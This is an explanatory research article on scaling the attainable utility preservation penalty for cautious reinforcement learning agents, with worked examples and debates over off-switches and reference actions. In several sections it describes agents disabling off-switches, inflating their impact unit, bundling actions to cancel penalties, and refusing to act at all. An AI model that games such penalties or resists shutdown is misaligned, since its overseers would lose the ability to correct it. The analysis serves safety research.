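# Normalizing and scaling the attainable utility penalty across tasks and environments

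## The penalty, its units and the weight λ

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a reinforcement learning method for making an agent cautious. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number its designers assign to situations and actions. AUP subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own. A weight, λ, sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty comes in arbitrary units, so a value of λ means little on its own. Most proposals therefore divide the penalty by a reference quantity, while others set λ by a procedure. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers proposed five choices of denominator, one of which is to have none, and two procedures for setting λ.

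### Side effects

Suppose an agent must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the agent walks through the vase and breaks it. A second agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use these cases to argue against a flat ban on irreversible change, which would save the vase but also forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making one. With a suitable weight, a penalty can exceed the value of the second or two saved by walking through the vase without exceeding the reward for the omelette.

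Designers cannot write a separate penalty for every possible side effect, so AUP relies on the observation that a side effect can hamper many goals at once. Damage to factory equipment hampers every goal that needs the equipment, and spilled paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor. The designers' true goal, which they specified incompletely, is probably among those hampered. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, therefore suggest defining a negative side effect as something that reduces the value attainable for the unknown true reward function. An agent that stays about as able as before to pursue many arbitrary goals will hopefully stay able to pursue the right one once its designers correct it.

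### The formula

A state s describes the agent's situation, and an action a leads from it to another state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1, so later rewards count for less. The attainable utility for a reward function is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent could collect from a given point onward. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the attainable utility after taking action a in state s, and the optimal value V*(s) is the Q-value of the best action in s. The action ∅ does nothing.

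The designers supply a primary reward function R for the task and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, which may be random. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty as the total change in auxiliary Q-values between acting and doing nothing:

Penalty(s,a) = |Q₁(s,a) − Q₁(s,∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s,a) − Qₙ(s,∅)|

The agent then maximizes this adjusted reward:

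R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) can be any positive quantity. The paper suggests using either the penalty of a mild action, such as making one paperclip, or the sum of the auxiliary Q-values under inaction.

The penalty uses absolute values, so it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Counting gains discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent expects its designers to switch it off unless it acts, hiding in the factory raises its auxiliary Q-values compared with being off, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. The comparison with ∅ starts afresh at every step, so inaction always has zero penalty and earlier actions add no further penalty.

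### A worked example

In an invented example, a robot stands two steps from a window, with a vase on the square in between. It can go straight through the vase, or go around it in four steps by moving aside, forward twice and back in. It receives a primary reward of 1 once, on the step that brings it to the window. Of the two auxiliary goals, one gives 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole, and the other gives 1 for every step that ends with the robot at the window. Let γ be 0.9 and Scale be 1.

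A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot that waits for one step and then goes to the window as fast as it can misses the first two of those rewards, so its Q-value for the window goal is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Straight ahead | Step aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
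| At the window | 8.1 | 9 | 7.29 |
| Penalty | 0 | 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 | 0 + 0.81 = 0.81 |

Even the harmless sidestep costs something, because it takes the robot further from the window. The remaining steps of each route carry small penalties of the same kind. Discounted and added up, they bring the total to 11.8 for the direct route and to about 3.0 for the detour. The primary reward, also discounted, is worth 0.9 by the direct route and 0.729 by the detour. The robot therefore compares three amounts:

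- straight through the vase: 0.9 − 11.8λ
- around the vase: 0.729 − 3.0λ
- standing still: 0

The agent does what its designers wanted only when λ is between about 0.019 and about 0.24. With a lower λ it breaks the vase, and with a higher one it never moves.

Both failures can occur beyond this example. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that a λ that is too small leaves the side effects in place, while one that is too large stops the agent from having the effects its task requires. They also cite Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier observation that the range of useful values can be very narrow and hard to find safely. In the example, the upper limit is twelve or thirteen times the lower one, but that margin is comfortable only for someone who already knows where the range lies.

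### What changes the penalty and leaves the world alone

Suppose the designers set the reward for each auxiliary success to 100 instead of 1. The two auxiliary goals are unchanged, since the best plan for each is the same, and the vase is no more fragile. But every penalty is now 100 times as large, and the useful range of λ drops to between 0.00019 and 0.0024. If the designers keep λ at 0.1, the robot stands still.

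An invariance proposition in the appendix of *Conservative Agency* makes this precise. Replacing every auxiliary reward X with cX + b, where c is positive and b is any constant, leaves the optimal plan for each goal unchanged. The Q-values become cQ + b/(1 − γ), because the agent collects the extra b at every step whatever it does. The penalty subtracts one Q-value from another, so the constant cancels and the penalty is multiplied by c. If the denominator is itself a penalty, it is also multiplied by c, and the adjusted reward does not change.

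The second half of the proposition concerns the primary reward. If the designers replace R by cR + b, they must multiply λ by c to keep the same behavior, since

cR + b − cλ · Penalty/Scale = c · R_AUP + b

and rescaling the whole objective does not alter which plan is best. In the example, a prize of 10 for reaching the window moves the useful range to between 0.19 and 2.4. No denominator made from auxiliary values can absorb this change, because it happens on the other side of the minus sign. So λ has two jobs. It expresses how cautious the agent should be, and, as Lindner and colleagues point out, it generally also has to convert the units of the penalty into the units of the reward.

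The penalty also depends on the number of auxiliary goals. The 2019 penalty is a sum over these goals, and the default experiment used 30 random ones. Using 60 random goals of the same kind would roughly double the penalty for any action, even though the action's effects would be the same. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) divides the sum by the number of goals, which removes this dependence but not the effect of the factor c. With 30 goals, a λ of 0.1 on the sum is therefore as strict as a λ of 3 on the average.

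The discount factor has a less even effect. With rewards of at most 1 per step, no Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). This limit is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 250 at γ = 0.996, the default in the 2019 experiments. Changing a parameter that many designers would consider a technical setting can therefore make the same λ 25 times as strict. In the example, the penalty for losing the vase is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 250 at γ = 0.996.

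The penalty for each of the robot's footsteps, however, is about 1 at either setting. A step in the wrong direction sets it back by a step or so, and a higher γ does not make the setback last longer. At γ = 0.996 the robot spares the vase for any λ above roughly 0.00003, while the upper limit of the useful range stays near 0.25. The lower limit is some 600 times lower than before, partly because the penalty for breaking the vase is larger and partly because the delay of a detour now loses almost no reward. The gridworld experiments in *Conservative Agency*, in which small simulated agents move about a grid, show the same imbalance at low γ. The penalty in those experiments had a denominator, and at low γ the agents faced a substantial penalty simply for moving, because their auxiliary Q-values depended so much on their immediate surroundings.

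The moment of comparison also affects the size of the penalty. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down within two steps unless it disables its off-switch, with staying on as the only auxiliary goal. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the penalty is 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second. Comparing the same act with shutdown itself gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996.

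### What a value of λ could mean

Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how strongly the designers suspect that they have misspecified the primary reward. This interpretation is sensible, but a designer with strong doubts about R still cannot tell whether to set λ to 0.1 or 100 without knowing c, γ and the number of goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list the lack of a principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety among the main limitations of the original method.

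In one idealized setting, λ can be derived mathematically. The 2022 paper on side effect regularization considers a human who reveals the true reward function with a fixed probability p at each step. Until then, the agent knows only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It does best by maximizing the average reward under that distribution, minus p/(1 − p) times the shortfall in attainable value compared with having done nothing from the start. If the human is expected to reveal the reward function around step 10, p is 0.1 and λ is 1/9. If p is 0.5, λ is 1, because an agent that will soon learn its real task should care more about keeping its options open.

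The weight p/(1 − p) needs no unit conversion because the reward and the penalty come from the same distribution, so multiplying every reward in it by c multiplies both terms by c. In AUP as designers use it, the two scales are not linked, because the primary reward comes from the task and the auxiliary rewards come from another source, often a random number generator. The derived formula also lets gains in ability offset losses, which AUP prevents by taking absolute values. So p/(1 − p) cannot simply replace λ in the AUP formula.

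### Constant and state-dependent denominators

The effect of dividing the penalty by Scale depends on whether Scale stays fixed as the agent moves between states. The papers don't make the following argument, but it needs only the formula. If Scale is the same number k in every state, dividing by it only changes the effective weight, because λ · Penalty/k equals (λ/k) · Penalty. The agent would behave the same way with no denominator and a weight of λ/k.

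Relabeling can still be useful, because k may differ between environments even if it is fixed within each. Dividing by the number of auxiliary goals works in this way, and so would dividing by 1/(1 − γ). Dividing by 1/(1 − γ) would make the penalty for the vase λ at either discount factor, but it would also make the penalty for each footstep 25 times smaller at γ = 0.996 than at 0.9. Without the division, the footstep penalty is about the same at both discount factors, so no single divisor can keep both penalties constant.

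If Scale varies from state to state, so does the effective weight on the penalty, λ/Scale(s). Within a single state this only shifts the balance between reward and penalty, but over several steps it can reverse the order of two plans. In another invented example, without discounting, a robot has a job that carries a raw penalty of 10. It can do the job at once in the workshop, or first walk to the warehouse, which adds a raw penalty of 1, and do it there for the same reward. The raw penalties total 10 for the workshop plan and 11 for the warehouse plan, so under any constant denominator the robot stays in the workshop, whatever the value of λ. If the denominator is instead 10 in the workshop and 50 in the warehouse, the scaled penalty is 10/10 = 1 for the workshop plan and 1/10 + 10/50 = 0.3 for the warehouse plan, so the robot walks to the warehouse.

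Designers may want some variation of this kind. The 2019 paper normalizes "with respect to the agent's situation", and a loss of 10 arguably matters more to an agent that can attain 20 than to one that can attain 500. But the variation also gives the agent an incentive to enter a state with a large denominator before it does something drastic.

### Three tests for a proposal

Lindner and colleagues expect designers to test a penalty and its weight λ in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. This testing is only useful if a λ that gave reasonable caution in one environment gives about the same caution in the next, where the auxiliary rewards, their number and the discount factor may all be different.

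*Can the agent change the denominator?* A constant passes this test because no action changes it. If the denominator depends on the state, the questions are which actions raise it, what the agent loses by taking them, and whether a capable planner would still find them worthwhile.

Attainable utility measures what an agent could achieve, so a more able agent has higher Q-values in the same room with the same vase. A denominator built from those values also rises, which makes the penalty for the same loss smaller. Greater ability can also increase the penalty. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent which predicts the consequences of its actions in fine detail will find that nearly everything it does changes something, and the penalty may then keep it from acting at all. If the designers respond by lowering λ, they also reduce the penalty for the changes they wanted to prevent.

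## Dividing by the impact of one small reference action

The first version of AUP, which Turner proposed in 2018, divides the penalty for an action by the penalty for a small, harmless one. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make a single paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. At every time step, the agent estimates how much sending that signal would change its attainable utilities, and this estimate is the impact unit. The designers then choose an impact budget N, the number of units the agent may use. They don't have to decide whether a raw penalty of 0.003 is large, because they can express it as a multiple of the impact of making one paperclip.

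This version scores plans a little differently from the 2019 formula. Each goal is a utility function, which gives a whole course of events a score between 0 and 1 instead of handing out a reward at every step. Attainable utility covers only a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon, and it is zero after shutdown. The penalty is a weighted sum of the changes in these values, with weights that add up to at most 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. In theory the auxiliary goals are all the utility functions that a computer could evaluate, with more weight on the simpler ones, though a working system would need a short list. The agent ranks its plans by

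adjusted utility = primary utility − total over all actions of Penalty / (N × unit)

so 1/N does the work of λ.

The agent calculates each penalty twice, once just after the action and once at the end of the plan, and applies the larger figure. The immediate figure covers changes that fade before the plan ends, such as a temporary self-improvement, while the long-term figure covers changes that develop slowly. The unit uses only the immediate figure, which is meant to isolate the energy used to make the paperclip.

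### Why the agent never exceeds the budget

Suppose an action has a scaled penalty of 1.2. Even if a plan containing that action achieves the primary goal perfectly, the plan's adjusted utility is at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Later actions cannot raise this limit, because each adds a penalty of zero or more. Doing nothing has no penalty, and its utility is at least 0. The agent therefore never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1, and by the same reasoning it never adopts a plan whose penalties add up to more than N units.

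A limit on each plan constrains the agent less if it makes a new plan at every step. Turner gives the example of a button with a scaled penalty of 0.1 and an expected gain of 0.5. If the gain keeps failing to arrive, an agent that counts only future penalties will keep pressing, because each new plan ignores the penalties already incurred. The 2018 formula therefore also subtracts the penalties of past actions from every plan except doing nothing. These past penalties accumulate over an epoch, a long period such as a hundred years, and then reset to zero. The 2019 formula doesn't count past penalties. Its agent keeps collecting reward, which can offset new penalties indefinitely, and Turner has acknowledged that this version lacks the properties that follow from bounded utility.

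The bound on utility also limits how far the designers can usefully raise N, although the proposal does not state this. No raw penalty exceeds 1, so once N × unit reaches 1, no single action can have a scaled penalty above 1. With a unit of 0.0001, the ban on single large actions stops having any effect at N = 10,000.

### The paint bucket

In Turner's first example, an agent stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can knock over the bucket, which paints the neighboring square, or enter the closet, or do nothing. The four auxiliary goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it, each with a weight of 1/4. The primary goal is the painted square. The unit is 0.5 and N is 1.

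If the agent does nothing for a step, it could still achieve any of the four goals afterwards, so each has an attainable utility of 1. Knocking over the bucket makes one goal, the unpainted square, unattainable, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet makes two goals unattainable, because the agent can't get out or reach the paint, so the penalty is 1/2. The table gives the adjusted utility with Turner's unit and with a unit half as large.

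| Action | Raw penalty | Unit 0.5 | Unit 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Enter the closet | 1/2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

With a unit of 0.5, the agent paints the square and then stops. With a unit of 0.25, painting scores the same as doing nothing, and with any smaller unit the agent stays where it is. Doubling N when the unit is 0.25 would restore the original behavior, because N and the unit appear in the formula only as a product.

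A unit of 0.5 is very large for making a paperclip, since it equals the penalty for walking into a closet with no way out. A realistic unit would be a small fraction of this, and the designers would need a correspondingly larger N for the agent to paint anything.

### The off-switch

In the second example, the agent stands in the leftmost of three squares and thinks a human is 95% likely to try to switch it off. It can disable the switch first. Its three auxiliary goals are to stand in the left, middle and right squares. If the human tries to switch it off, doing nothing leaves every attainable utility at 0, while disabling the switch keeps each at 1. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 0.95, and dividing by the unit of 0.5 gives 1.9. The agent leaves the switch alone even if its primary goal is to reach the right square, which shutdown would prevent.

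The agent also has little reason to shut itself down, because doing so brings a small penalty and no gain. Shutting down would remove its options only in the 5% of cases in which it would have stayed on, so the scaled penalty is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

A cap at 1 would not protect the switch if shutdown seemed unlikely. If the agent puts the chance of shutdown at 0.1%, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is only 0.002. But the gain shrinks as well, although Turner does not calculate this. With a chance p of shutdown, disabling the switch raises the expected primary utility by at most p and incurs a penalty of p/(N × unit), which is 2p here. The penalty is therefore at least twice the gain, whether p is 0.95 or 0.001. In this small world the switch is safe as long as N × unit stays below 1. Once it reaches 1, the cap can no longer ban any single action either. The result depends on the penalty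 counting all three goals fully. If shutdown affected the auxiliary goals much less than the primary one, the gain from disabling the switch could exceed the penalty.

### Why the auxiliary rewards' units cancel

The unit is a penalty, so the invariance that Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 applies to it too. If the designers multiply the auxiliary utilities in the paint example by 100, the penalty for painting becomes 25 and the unit becomes 50, so the ratio is still 1/2. Adding a constant to every auxiliary utility changes neither the penalty nor the unit. The 2019 paper's experiments used the total value of the auxiliary goals as the denominator, so they give no direct evidence about a paperclip unit.

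In the 2018 formulation, all utilities lie between 0 and 1 by convention, which sets the scale of the primary goal, but designers can still choose what a finished task scores within that range. An agent whose finished task scores 0.01 will accept only a hundredth of the impact it would accept if the task scored 1.

Turner also expected the unit to adjust the penalty automatically when the horizon changes, provided that the horizon is long. Whether it does depends on the reference action. In the earlier vase example, the discount factor γ stands in for the horizon, and the vase's raw penalty is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 250 at γ = 0.996. If the reference action is the robot's harmless step to the side, its own penalty is about 0.8 at the lower setting and 1 at the higher one, so the vase's scaled penalty rises from about 12 units to about 250. Now suppose the reference action uses up something for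 good and so lowers one auxiliary reward by 0.01 at every later step. Its penalty is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 2.5 at γ = 0.996, so the vase's scaled penalty is 100 units at both. This makes a paperclip a sensible choice and a footstep a poor one, because the energy used to make a paperclip does not come back.

### Inflating the unit

An agent with a larger unit can do more damage within the same budget. It could enlarge the unit by, for instance, wasting most of its energy supply, so that making one more paperclip takes a noticeable share of what remains. Turner's safeguard applies a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit, which effectively bans such actions because no plan can earn more than 1.

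A commenter asked how the agent would recognize such actions. Turner answered that they are the actions that strictly increase the expected penalty of making a paperclip. The commenter replied that this would by default rule out about half of all actions, a serious problem for an agent with only a few small actions to choose from, and Turner conceded the point. Almost any action will move the estimate slightly up or down, and the rule excludes every action that raises it, even slightly.

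### An unusual reference action

The reference action can also have a large effect in some situations. If the device holds the last of the fuel, making a paperclip could prevent the agent from doing anything else. Turner suggests calculating the penalties of 50 similar small actions at each step, taking the smallest nonzero penalty, and then using the smallest such value from the whole history. The unit is then at most the impact of making a paperclip, and a spike in one estimate does not increase the budget.

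This running minimum also makes the ban on inflation largely unnecessary, though Turner presents the two together. An action that raises the current estimate cannot raise a minimum that already includes the earlier one. The agent could gain only by preventing the unit from falling. Designers who adopt the running minimum could therefore drop the ban, which rules out half the agent's actions, but this would leave the smaller loophole open.

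For some agents, it is hard to identify a small reference action. Another commenter considered a chatbot whose actions are strings of text. If the reference action is a meaningless string, every meaningful message may receive far too large a penalty. If it is an imitation of what a human would write, the unit will usually be moderate but occasionally huge, because people sometimes do things with large consequences. The agent could then do nearly anything within its budget, however small N is. Turner replied that the designers would start with a small N and raise it only until the agent became useful, and that the unit probably varied less than the commenter feared.

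Slowly raising N compensates for a unit that is consistently too small or too large, but not for one that changes suddenly. A running minimum helps with sudden increases because a large value can't raise it. The commenter was responding to the 2019 paper, which has no running minimum. With one, the chatbot's unit would settle near the impact of the most trivial human message it had considered, and ordinary messages would again get large penalties.

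### A unit of zero

If the reference action changes nothing, the formula divides by zero. In that case the agent applies the penalty of 1.01 to every action except inaction, and so does nothing. This happens, for example, when the agent is certain to be off by the end of the epoch whatever it does. All its long-term attainable utilities are then zero, and without the rule it would have no long-term penalty to restrain it. Turner adds that the agent could signal when the rule applies, so that its designers can take it offline.

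### A minimum that never rises

Turner wanted the running minimum to keep the unit in line with current circumstances, and mentioned strange beliefs about shutdown as one thing that might distort it. The minimum works when a distortion makes the unit too large, but if one makes it too small, the unit can't rise again, because the minimum covers every unit the agent has ever calculated. Past penalties, by contrast, reset to zero at the end of each epoch.

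This could happen in the paint example. Suppose that for one step the agent believes it is 95% likely to be off at the next step, whatever it does. All attainable utilities, and the differences between them, shrink to a twentieth of their size, so the unit falls from 0.5 to 0.025. The belief turns out to be wrong, and the penalty for painting returns to 0.25, but the unit stays at 0.025. The scaled penalty is now 10, so the agent no longer paints. The designers would have to raise N from 1 to 20 to restore the old behavior.

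Ordinary estimation errors have the same effect over time. If one estimate in a thousand is a tenth of its true value, and the errors are independent, an agent that checks 50 actions per step has about a 63% chance of getting at least one such error within 20 steps. The rule for zero does not help because it ignores only estimates of exactly 0. Those stop the agent for one step, but an estimate of a billionth can stop it permanently.

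This failure makes the agent too cautious, and designers who notice it can correct it by raising N. But the raised N is safe only while the unit is the faulty minimum. If somebody later resets the history, or copies the N of 20 to a new agent whose unit is still 0.5, the budget is twenty times what the designers intended. Taking the minimum over a recent window would let the unit recover, but an agent could then raise the current estimates and wait for the low ones to drop out of the window.

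When a commenter objected that taking the minimum over 50 actions would make a useless agent much more likely, Turner agreed that this was probably something to avoid. The 2018 version was meant to permit nothing bad, and Turner expected that others could relax it later without losing safety.

### An omnipotent agent

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, a short reference article on AI alignment, set a demanding standard for such proposals. Ideally, even an agent that suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe should be unable to greatly influence the future without the measure registering a high impact. *Omni Test*, an article about this standard, defends it by analogy. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket, it would fix the bug, however rare such alignments are. Likewise, designers should not make an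 agent's safety depend on a guess about what it will never be able to do.

Turner's agent passes the test because of the rule for a zero unit. An omnipotent agent can reverse anything, so making a paperclip takes nothing away from any goal and the unit is zero. The rule then gives every action a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the 1 that a perfect result is worth, so the agent does nothing. This is the kind of safe failure that *Omni Test* calls for. Turner described the result as trivial and unrepresentative of how the agent would generally behave.

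It is also fragile, because an agent that is slightly less than omnipotent has a tiny unit rather than a unit of zero. The outcome then depends on whether greater ability reduces the penalty for dangerous actions as fast as it reduces the penalty for making paperclips. In an invented example, making a paperclip has a penalty of 0.0001 and seizing a factory has a penalty of 0.5, or 5,000 units. With N at 1,000, the agent cannot seize the factory. Then it becomes far better at repairing damage and replacing what it has used. If the paperclip penalty falls to a thousandth of its old value and the factory penalty falls to a ten-thousandth, seizing the factory has a penalty of only 500 units, which is within the limit. Using the running minimum doesn't prevent this, because the minimum falls along with the paperclip penalty.

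### A solar system of computers

Turner thought a less extreme case was more informative, in which an agent has a solar system's worth of matter arranged for computing. Making a paperclip uses a smaller share of this agent's resources, so the unit shrinks, and Turner expected the penalties for its other actions to shrink too. The budget, N, would then permit roughly the same impact as before. The agent might still make several times as many paperclips, because N limits how much it changes its attainable utilities, and a cleverer agent can find ways to make more paperclips within that limit.

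The argument depends on the agent keeping its new resources. If it had them only for a while, for example during a test in a large simulated world, the running minimum would stay at the tiny unit after they were gone. If the agent then returned to a small workshop, every task there would carry too large a penalty to be worth doing.

An agent might also try to improve its own abilities. Turner conjectured that the penalty would prevent runaway self-improvement and limit the agent to the small, task-specific improvements its primary goal required, because a general improvement raises attainable utility for nearly every auxiliary goal. Turner acknowledged having no formal treatment of self-improvement.

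### Whether the agent keeps to its plans

An agent that expected to evaluate its plans differently later would have a reason to restrict its own future choices now, or to escape the penalty before it applied. Turner proved that the 2018 agent's evaluations do not change in this way. Partway through a plan, the penalties it has already incurred equal the ones it expected, so the plan's total penalty is the same as when it started. The proof assumes a constant unit, but the proposal recalculates the unit at every step.

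Turner argued informally that an agent should not expect its future estimates of the unit to differ systematically from its present ones, because if it expected its beliefs to shift in a particular direction, it would have shifted them already. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but it does not apply to a running minimum, which can fall but not rise.

Suppose the minimum so far is 0.5 and the next estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The expected estimate is still 0.5, but the next minimum will be either 0.4 or 0.5. Painting has a scaled penalty of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 now, and at the next step the penalty will be either 0.625 or 0.5, averaging about 0.56. An agent that foresees this can still make plans that it will keep, but it has an incentive to act early, while penalties are lower. An agent that assumes the current unit will last may start a plan and then abandon it halfway.

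### Splitting actions into smaller ones

The total penalty also depends on how behavior is divided into actions. Suppose the first half of a maneuver lowers every attainable utility by 0.3 and the second half raises it by 0.3. If the agent performs the maneuver as a single action, the changes cancel and the penalty is 0. If it performs the halves separately, the penalty is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. With a unit of 0.5 and N at 1, the scaled penalty is 1.2, and the agent never performs the maneuver.

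Splitting can never reduce the total, because the distance between two points is at most the length of any route between them. Making a paperclip is still one action with the same unit, so the scaled penalty also stays the same or rises. Turner found this reassuring because finer time steps cannot make the agent more reckless. But an N chosen for a robot that makes one decision per second may also be too strict if the robot makes ten.

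A commenter pointed out the opposite danger. If the agent submits its actions in bundles of three, a first action that dangerously reduces its attainable utilities and a third that dangerously increases them can cancel, making the bundle look harmless. Turner replied that actions in the real world are fine enough to prevent this. The commenter agreed that small actions would solve the problem, but said that any argument for the method's safety must then assume small actions, and that Turner had not stated this assumption. Turner answered that the paper had never claimed the method was safe for highly capable AI.

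### The chance of being switched off

In the most serious objection to the paperclip unit, a commenter doubted that the agent could do anything useful. People might understand and accept the paperclip device but be slightly more likely to switch the agent off if it does anything else. Shutdown reduces every attainable utility to zero, so even a slight change in its probability affects all the auxiliary goals at once.

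Suppose, hypothetically, that a paperclip has a penalty of 0.0001 and the agent's attainable utilities are all close to 1. If tidying a shelf raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 1.1%, every attainable utility falls by about 0.001, so tidying receives a penalty of about ten units, not counting its other effects. The unit doesn't include long-term effects like shutdown risk, because Turner calculates it from the immediate penalty to exclude them.

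Turner agreed that this might be true and had already listed it as an open problem, but replied that the effect could be useful. Turner argued that the more people approve of an action, the less it changes the chance of shutdown, so the agent would favor approved actions. Turner also said that the penalty could be too restrictive, but did not yet know whether it was.

The reply faces a difficulty because the penalty counts decreases in the chance of shutdown as well as increases. If people tend to switch off idle machines, a welcome action makes shutdown less likely than inaction does, and the agent is penalized for the difference. Turner's proposal contains a partial remedy, in which the designers commit to leaving the agent on until the epoch ends unless it behaves badly or signals that its unit is zero. Idleness would then carry no extra risk of shutdown, and harmless work would barely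 change that risk. The remedy works only if the agent is almost certain that the designers will keep their commitment, since with a unit of 0.0001, a doubt of one in a thousand counts as much as ten paperclips.

The commenter thought approval would help, but not enough. An agent that avoids changing its chance of shutdown still would not stop an asteroid, even if it knew everyone wanted it to. The more the method depends on human approval, the further it moves from Turner's goal of a measure of impact that makes no reference to human values. The commenter also noted that a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy all but one of Turner's requirements for an impact measure, although an agent with that penalty would never act. Yudkowsky had already made usefulness part of the definition by requiring that a safe measure count some strategies as low impact.

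Turner later reported a tentative reformulation of the long-term penalty that would remove the noise caused by changes in the chance of shutdown and keep the total penalty from rising when actions are more fine-grained.

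## Dividing by the total value of the auxiliary goals

In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the total auxiliary value that remains within the agent's reach if it does nothing for a step:

Scale(s) = Q₁(s,∅) + … + Qₙ(s,∅)

The scaled penalty is therefore the change an action makes as a fraction of everything the agent could otherwise attain. The designers don't have to find a harmless reference action, and the agent has already estimated every term in the sum to calculate the penalty.

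### The penalty as a fraction

In the earlier vase example, with γ at 0.9, the total value of the auxiliary goals under inaction is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1. Dividing by this total gives a scaled penalty of 10.9/18.1, about 0.60, for walking through the vase and 0.81/18.1, about 0.045, for the harmless sidestep. If the designers multiply every auxiliary reward by 100, the numerator and denominator of each fraction also grow by a factor of 100, so the scaled penalties stay the same.

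The number of auxiliary goals also cancels, because extra goals raise both the penalty and the total. Extra goals only make the fraction depend less on which rewards the designers happened to draw. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2019 experiments, reports that five random goals were enough, although its closing chapter gives the number as over a dozen.

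Raising γ to 0.996 lowers the vase's fraction only from 0.60 to 0.50, because the loss and the total both grow. The sidestep's fraction falls from 0.045 to 0.002, because a short setback stays the same size while the total grows.

The auxiliary rewards must be positive for this to work. With negative rewards the total could be zero, which makes the fraction undefined, or below zero, which turns the penalty into a bonus. If the total were −50, an action that changed it by 10 would have a scaled penalty of −0.2, and the agent would gain 0.2λ by causing the change. Positive rewards also cap the penalty for destruction, though not the penalty for gains in ability. An agent cannot lose more than everything it could attain, so a loss has a scaled penalty of at most 1, and a single purely destructive action reduces the agent's reward by at most λ.

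### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested this version in five small levels. In each level, the agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Four levels have a goal cell, which gives a primary reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the other level, Offset, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt.

The researchers also kept a score that the agent never saw. It was the primary reward, minus 2 if the agent caused the side effect that the level was built to test. An agent scored 1 if it reached the goal without the side effect, −1 if it reached the goal with it, and 0 if it did nothing. In Correction, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best possible score there is 0.

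Each trial used a new set of 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The default settings were γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The basic agent learned by trial and error. It moved at random for 4,000 episodes, then spent 2,000 more mostly choosing the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes moving at random. A second agent had a perfect model of the level and planned nine steps ahead. To measure an action's penalty, it compared taking the action and then waiting until step nine with waiting the whole time.

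| Level | Side effect | No penalty | AUP, one-step comparison | AUP, nine-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
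| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The researchers then varied λ for the one-step agent. In Options, the agent wedged the crate when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any level that had one. Turner suggests that designers could lower λ until the agent becomes useful. In the sweep over γ, results in Options were best at about 0.996. Lower values led to heavy penalties for ordinary movement, and values closer to 1 made the auxiliary Q-values take longer to learn.

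These results are good evidence that AUP can work with this denominator in small worlds, but weak evidence for choosing this denominator, because none of the variants the researchers tested changed or removed it. Those variants compared each action with the starting state, compared it with a history of complete inaction, or counted only losses, and each failed at least one level.

### Why nobody finishes when λ exceeds 1

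The limit at 1 follows from the formula. Entering the goal cell ends the episode, after which the agent can collect nothing for any auxiliary goal. Every auxiliary Q-value for that action is therefore zero, and the penalty equals the whole of what the agent could have attained by waiting. This is also the denominator, so

R_AUP = 1 − λ · Scale/Scale = 1 − λ

At the default λ of 0.67 the agent keeps a net reward of 0.33 for finishing. Above 1 the net reward is negative, and standing still, which earns 0, is better. (If the last step itself brings some auxiliary reward, the limit rises slightly. With a reward of 0.5 on that step and a Q-value of 200, it is 1.0025.)

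Turner points out that the limit is the same even though the levels differ and the auxiliary rewards are random. This is an advantage over the raw penalty, because a designer who moves the agent to another level with a goal reward of 1 knows in advance that λ must stay below 1. If the goal reward were 10, the limit would be 10.

But the limit comes from the episode ending, not from any harm the agent does. An agent that touches nothing on its way still incurs the full penalty of λ on its last step, because ending the episode counts as losing all the auxiliary value. In the vase example, the episode continues after the robot reaches the window, and the robot still takes the safe route with λ as high as 4.4.

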